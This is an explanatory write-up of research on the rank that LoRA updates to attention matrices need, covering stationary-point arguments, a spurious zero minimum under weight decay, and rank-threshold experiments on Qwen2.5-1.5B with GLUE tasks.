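For query matrices, four examples with 20 tokens each give a rank bound of $80-4 = 76$, which is below the head dimension of 128 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A similar bound holds for key matrices. For value matrices, which determine the information that attention passes on, the bound uses the sum of the ranks of the attention matrices instead of the number of key tokens.

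These bounds also hold when training adapts several consecutive attention layers. Updates to earlier layers then change the inputs to later ones, so the bounds depend on ranks at the global minimiser, and a user cannot compute them exactly before training.

### Why a small perturbation makes stationary points rank-deficient

A low-rank global minimiser may exist without training ever reaching it. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues therefore also study the stationary points of the factored problem, using the perturbed objective

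$$\ell(UV^\top) + \tfrac\lambda2\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right) + \tfrac12\langle P,RR^\top\rangle.$$

Here too $R$ is $U$ stacked on $V$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\left(\begin{bmatrix}0 & G\\ G^\top & 0\end{bmatrix} + \lambda I + P\right)R = 0.$$

As in the count of cost matrices for semidefinite programs, a factor $R$ with $r$ independent columns imposes $r(r+1)/2$ conditions on the symmetric matrix in brackets. This matrix depends on the factors only through $G$. Moving $X$ in a direction that leaves $\Phi(X)$ unchanged does not change the loss, so $G$ is perpendicular to all such directions and lies in a space of dimension $d$. When $r(r+1)/2 > d$, there are more conditions than free parameters, and the matrices $P$ for which some $G$ still satisfies every condition form a set of measure zero.

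For almost every $P$, however small, every stationary point then has dependent columns. A bottleneck rank of 1,000 requires 45 columns. The argument uses only the gradient, so it does not require convexity and applies to saddle points as well as local minima. Jang and colleagues use the same count, but only for a linearised loss.

If the largest singular value of $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and $r$ is at least the rank of some solution $X^*$, a global minimiser of the perturbed problem is within $\varepsilon\|X^*\|_*$ of the original minimum. This bound does not apply to other stationary points.

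With one adapted layer and positive weight decay, the perturbation is unnecessary. Since $\ell$ depends on $X$ only through $XH$, its gradient has the form $G = AH^\top$ for some matrix $A$. Every column of $V$ therefore lies in the column space of $H$, by the stationarity equation $G^\top U = -\lambda V$. The factors $U$ and $V$ have the same kernel, as at any stationary point of the nuclear norm problem, so $R$ has rank at most $\min(m,\operatorname{rank}H)$. With 128 rows and 80 independent inputs, any 81 columns of $R$ are linearly dependent, whereas the count requires 143.

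### A spurious minimum at zero

Rank deficiency proves optimality when the loss is convex, but it does not here. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the update is a single number $t = u_1v_1+\dots+u_rv_r$ and the loss is

$$g(t) = a(t^2-1)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 1$, the objective is 1 when all the factors are zero. When one column has $u = v = 1$ and the others are zero, the loss is 0 and the objective is 0.1. Yet the zero factor is a strict local minimum. Near zero, the loss falls by about $2t^2$, which is of fourth order in the factors, while weight decay rises at second order. Small nonzero entries in any column therefore raise the objective.

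The example works for every rank $r \ge 2$. It also holds under every perturbation with $\|P\|_F \le \varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon < 1$, as long as $a > \lambda+\varepsilon$. All the columns of the spurious minimum are zero, so adding more columns does not remove it.

This does not contradict the zero-column theorem, which requires a convex loss. The second derivative of $g$ at zero is $-4a$, so $g$ curves downwards there and is not convex. The filling inequality and the scaling equality both hold, because the gradient of $g$ and the penalty are both zero there. Only the tangent inequality fails, because it would require $g(1) \ge g(0)$, but $g(1) = 0$ and $g(0) = a$.

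Without perturbation, gradient descent from the standard LoRA initialisation, with $V = 0$ and $U$ random, converges to this minimum. The gradient of the loss is zero because $t = 0$, so $V$ stays at zero while weight decay shrinks $U$. However, the barrier is low, since with $u = v$ in a single column the objective rises only to about 1.001 before it falls.

The theorem of Kim and colleagues does not cover this example either. It assumes restricted strong convexity, which would force the gradient of the loss to change in the right direction between zero and the solution, and here the gradient does not. The failure occurs at zero, where the rank and norm are both zero, so checking for a high rank or a large norm would not detect it.

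A similar trap can occur in a real model. If the largest singular value of the loss gradient $G$ at the pretrained weights is below $\lambda$, the zero update is a strict local minimum for any number of columns, because the term $\langle G,UV^\top\rangle$ is too small to offset the weight decay. The zero update would be the best one if the loss were convex, but a deep network may have a better one. If training returns to zero, a smaller $\lambda$ is worth trying.

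### The rank threshold in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues tested their rank bound on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They used SST-2 again, along with MNLI and RTE, which involve judging whether one passage follows from another. They adapted only the query matrix of one attention head in each of layers 7 and 8. They first trained the classification layer for ten epochs, then froze it along with the rest of the model.

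To estimate the threshold, they trained an update with 128 columns, enough to represent any change to such a query matrix. They then counted the eigenvalues above $10^{-4}$ in matrices that describe the inputs to the adapted block and the later computation that depends on it. Each block's threshold is the smaller of its two counts, and they used the larger of the two blocks' thresholds.

The estimate reached the maximum of 128 with 100 training examples and was lower with four. In both cases, ranks below the threshold gave higher training losses, and ranks at or above it gave nearly identical curves that approached the loss of full fine-tuning.

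The agreement at high ranks fits the theorem, which implies that limiting the rank does not raise the global minimum if the limit is large enough. The runs with four examples are more informative than those with 100, because with 100 examples a rank of 128 can represent every possible update, and the theorem isn't needed to explain the agreement. The theorem does not predict the worse results at low ranks. It gives only an upper bound on the rank that some solution needs, so smaller ranks could work equally well.

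Similar final losses do not prove that the runs reached a global minimum, since they could all have stopped at the same suboptimal loss. Each curve comes from a single run, without error bars. The estimate requires training at the maximum rank first, so it is more useful for explaining a choice of rank afterwards than for making one.
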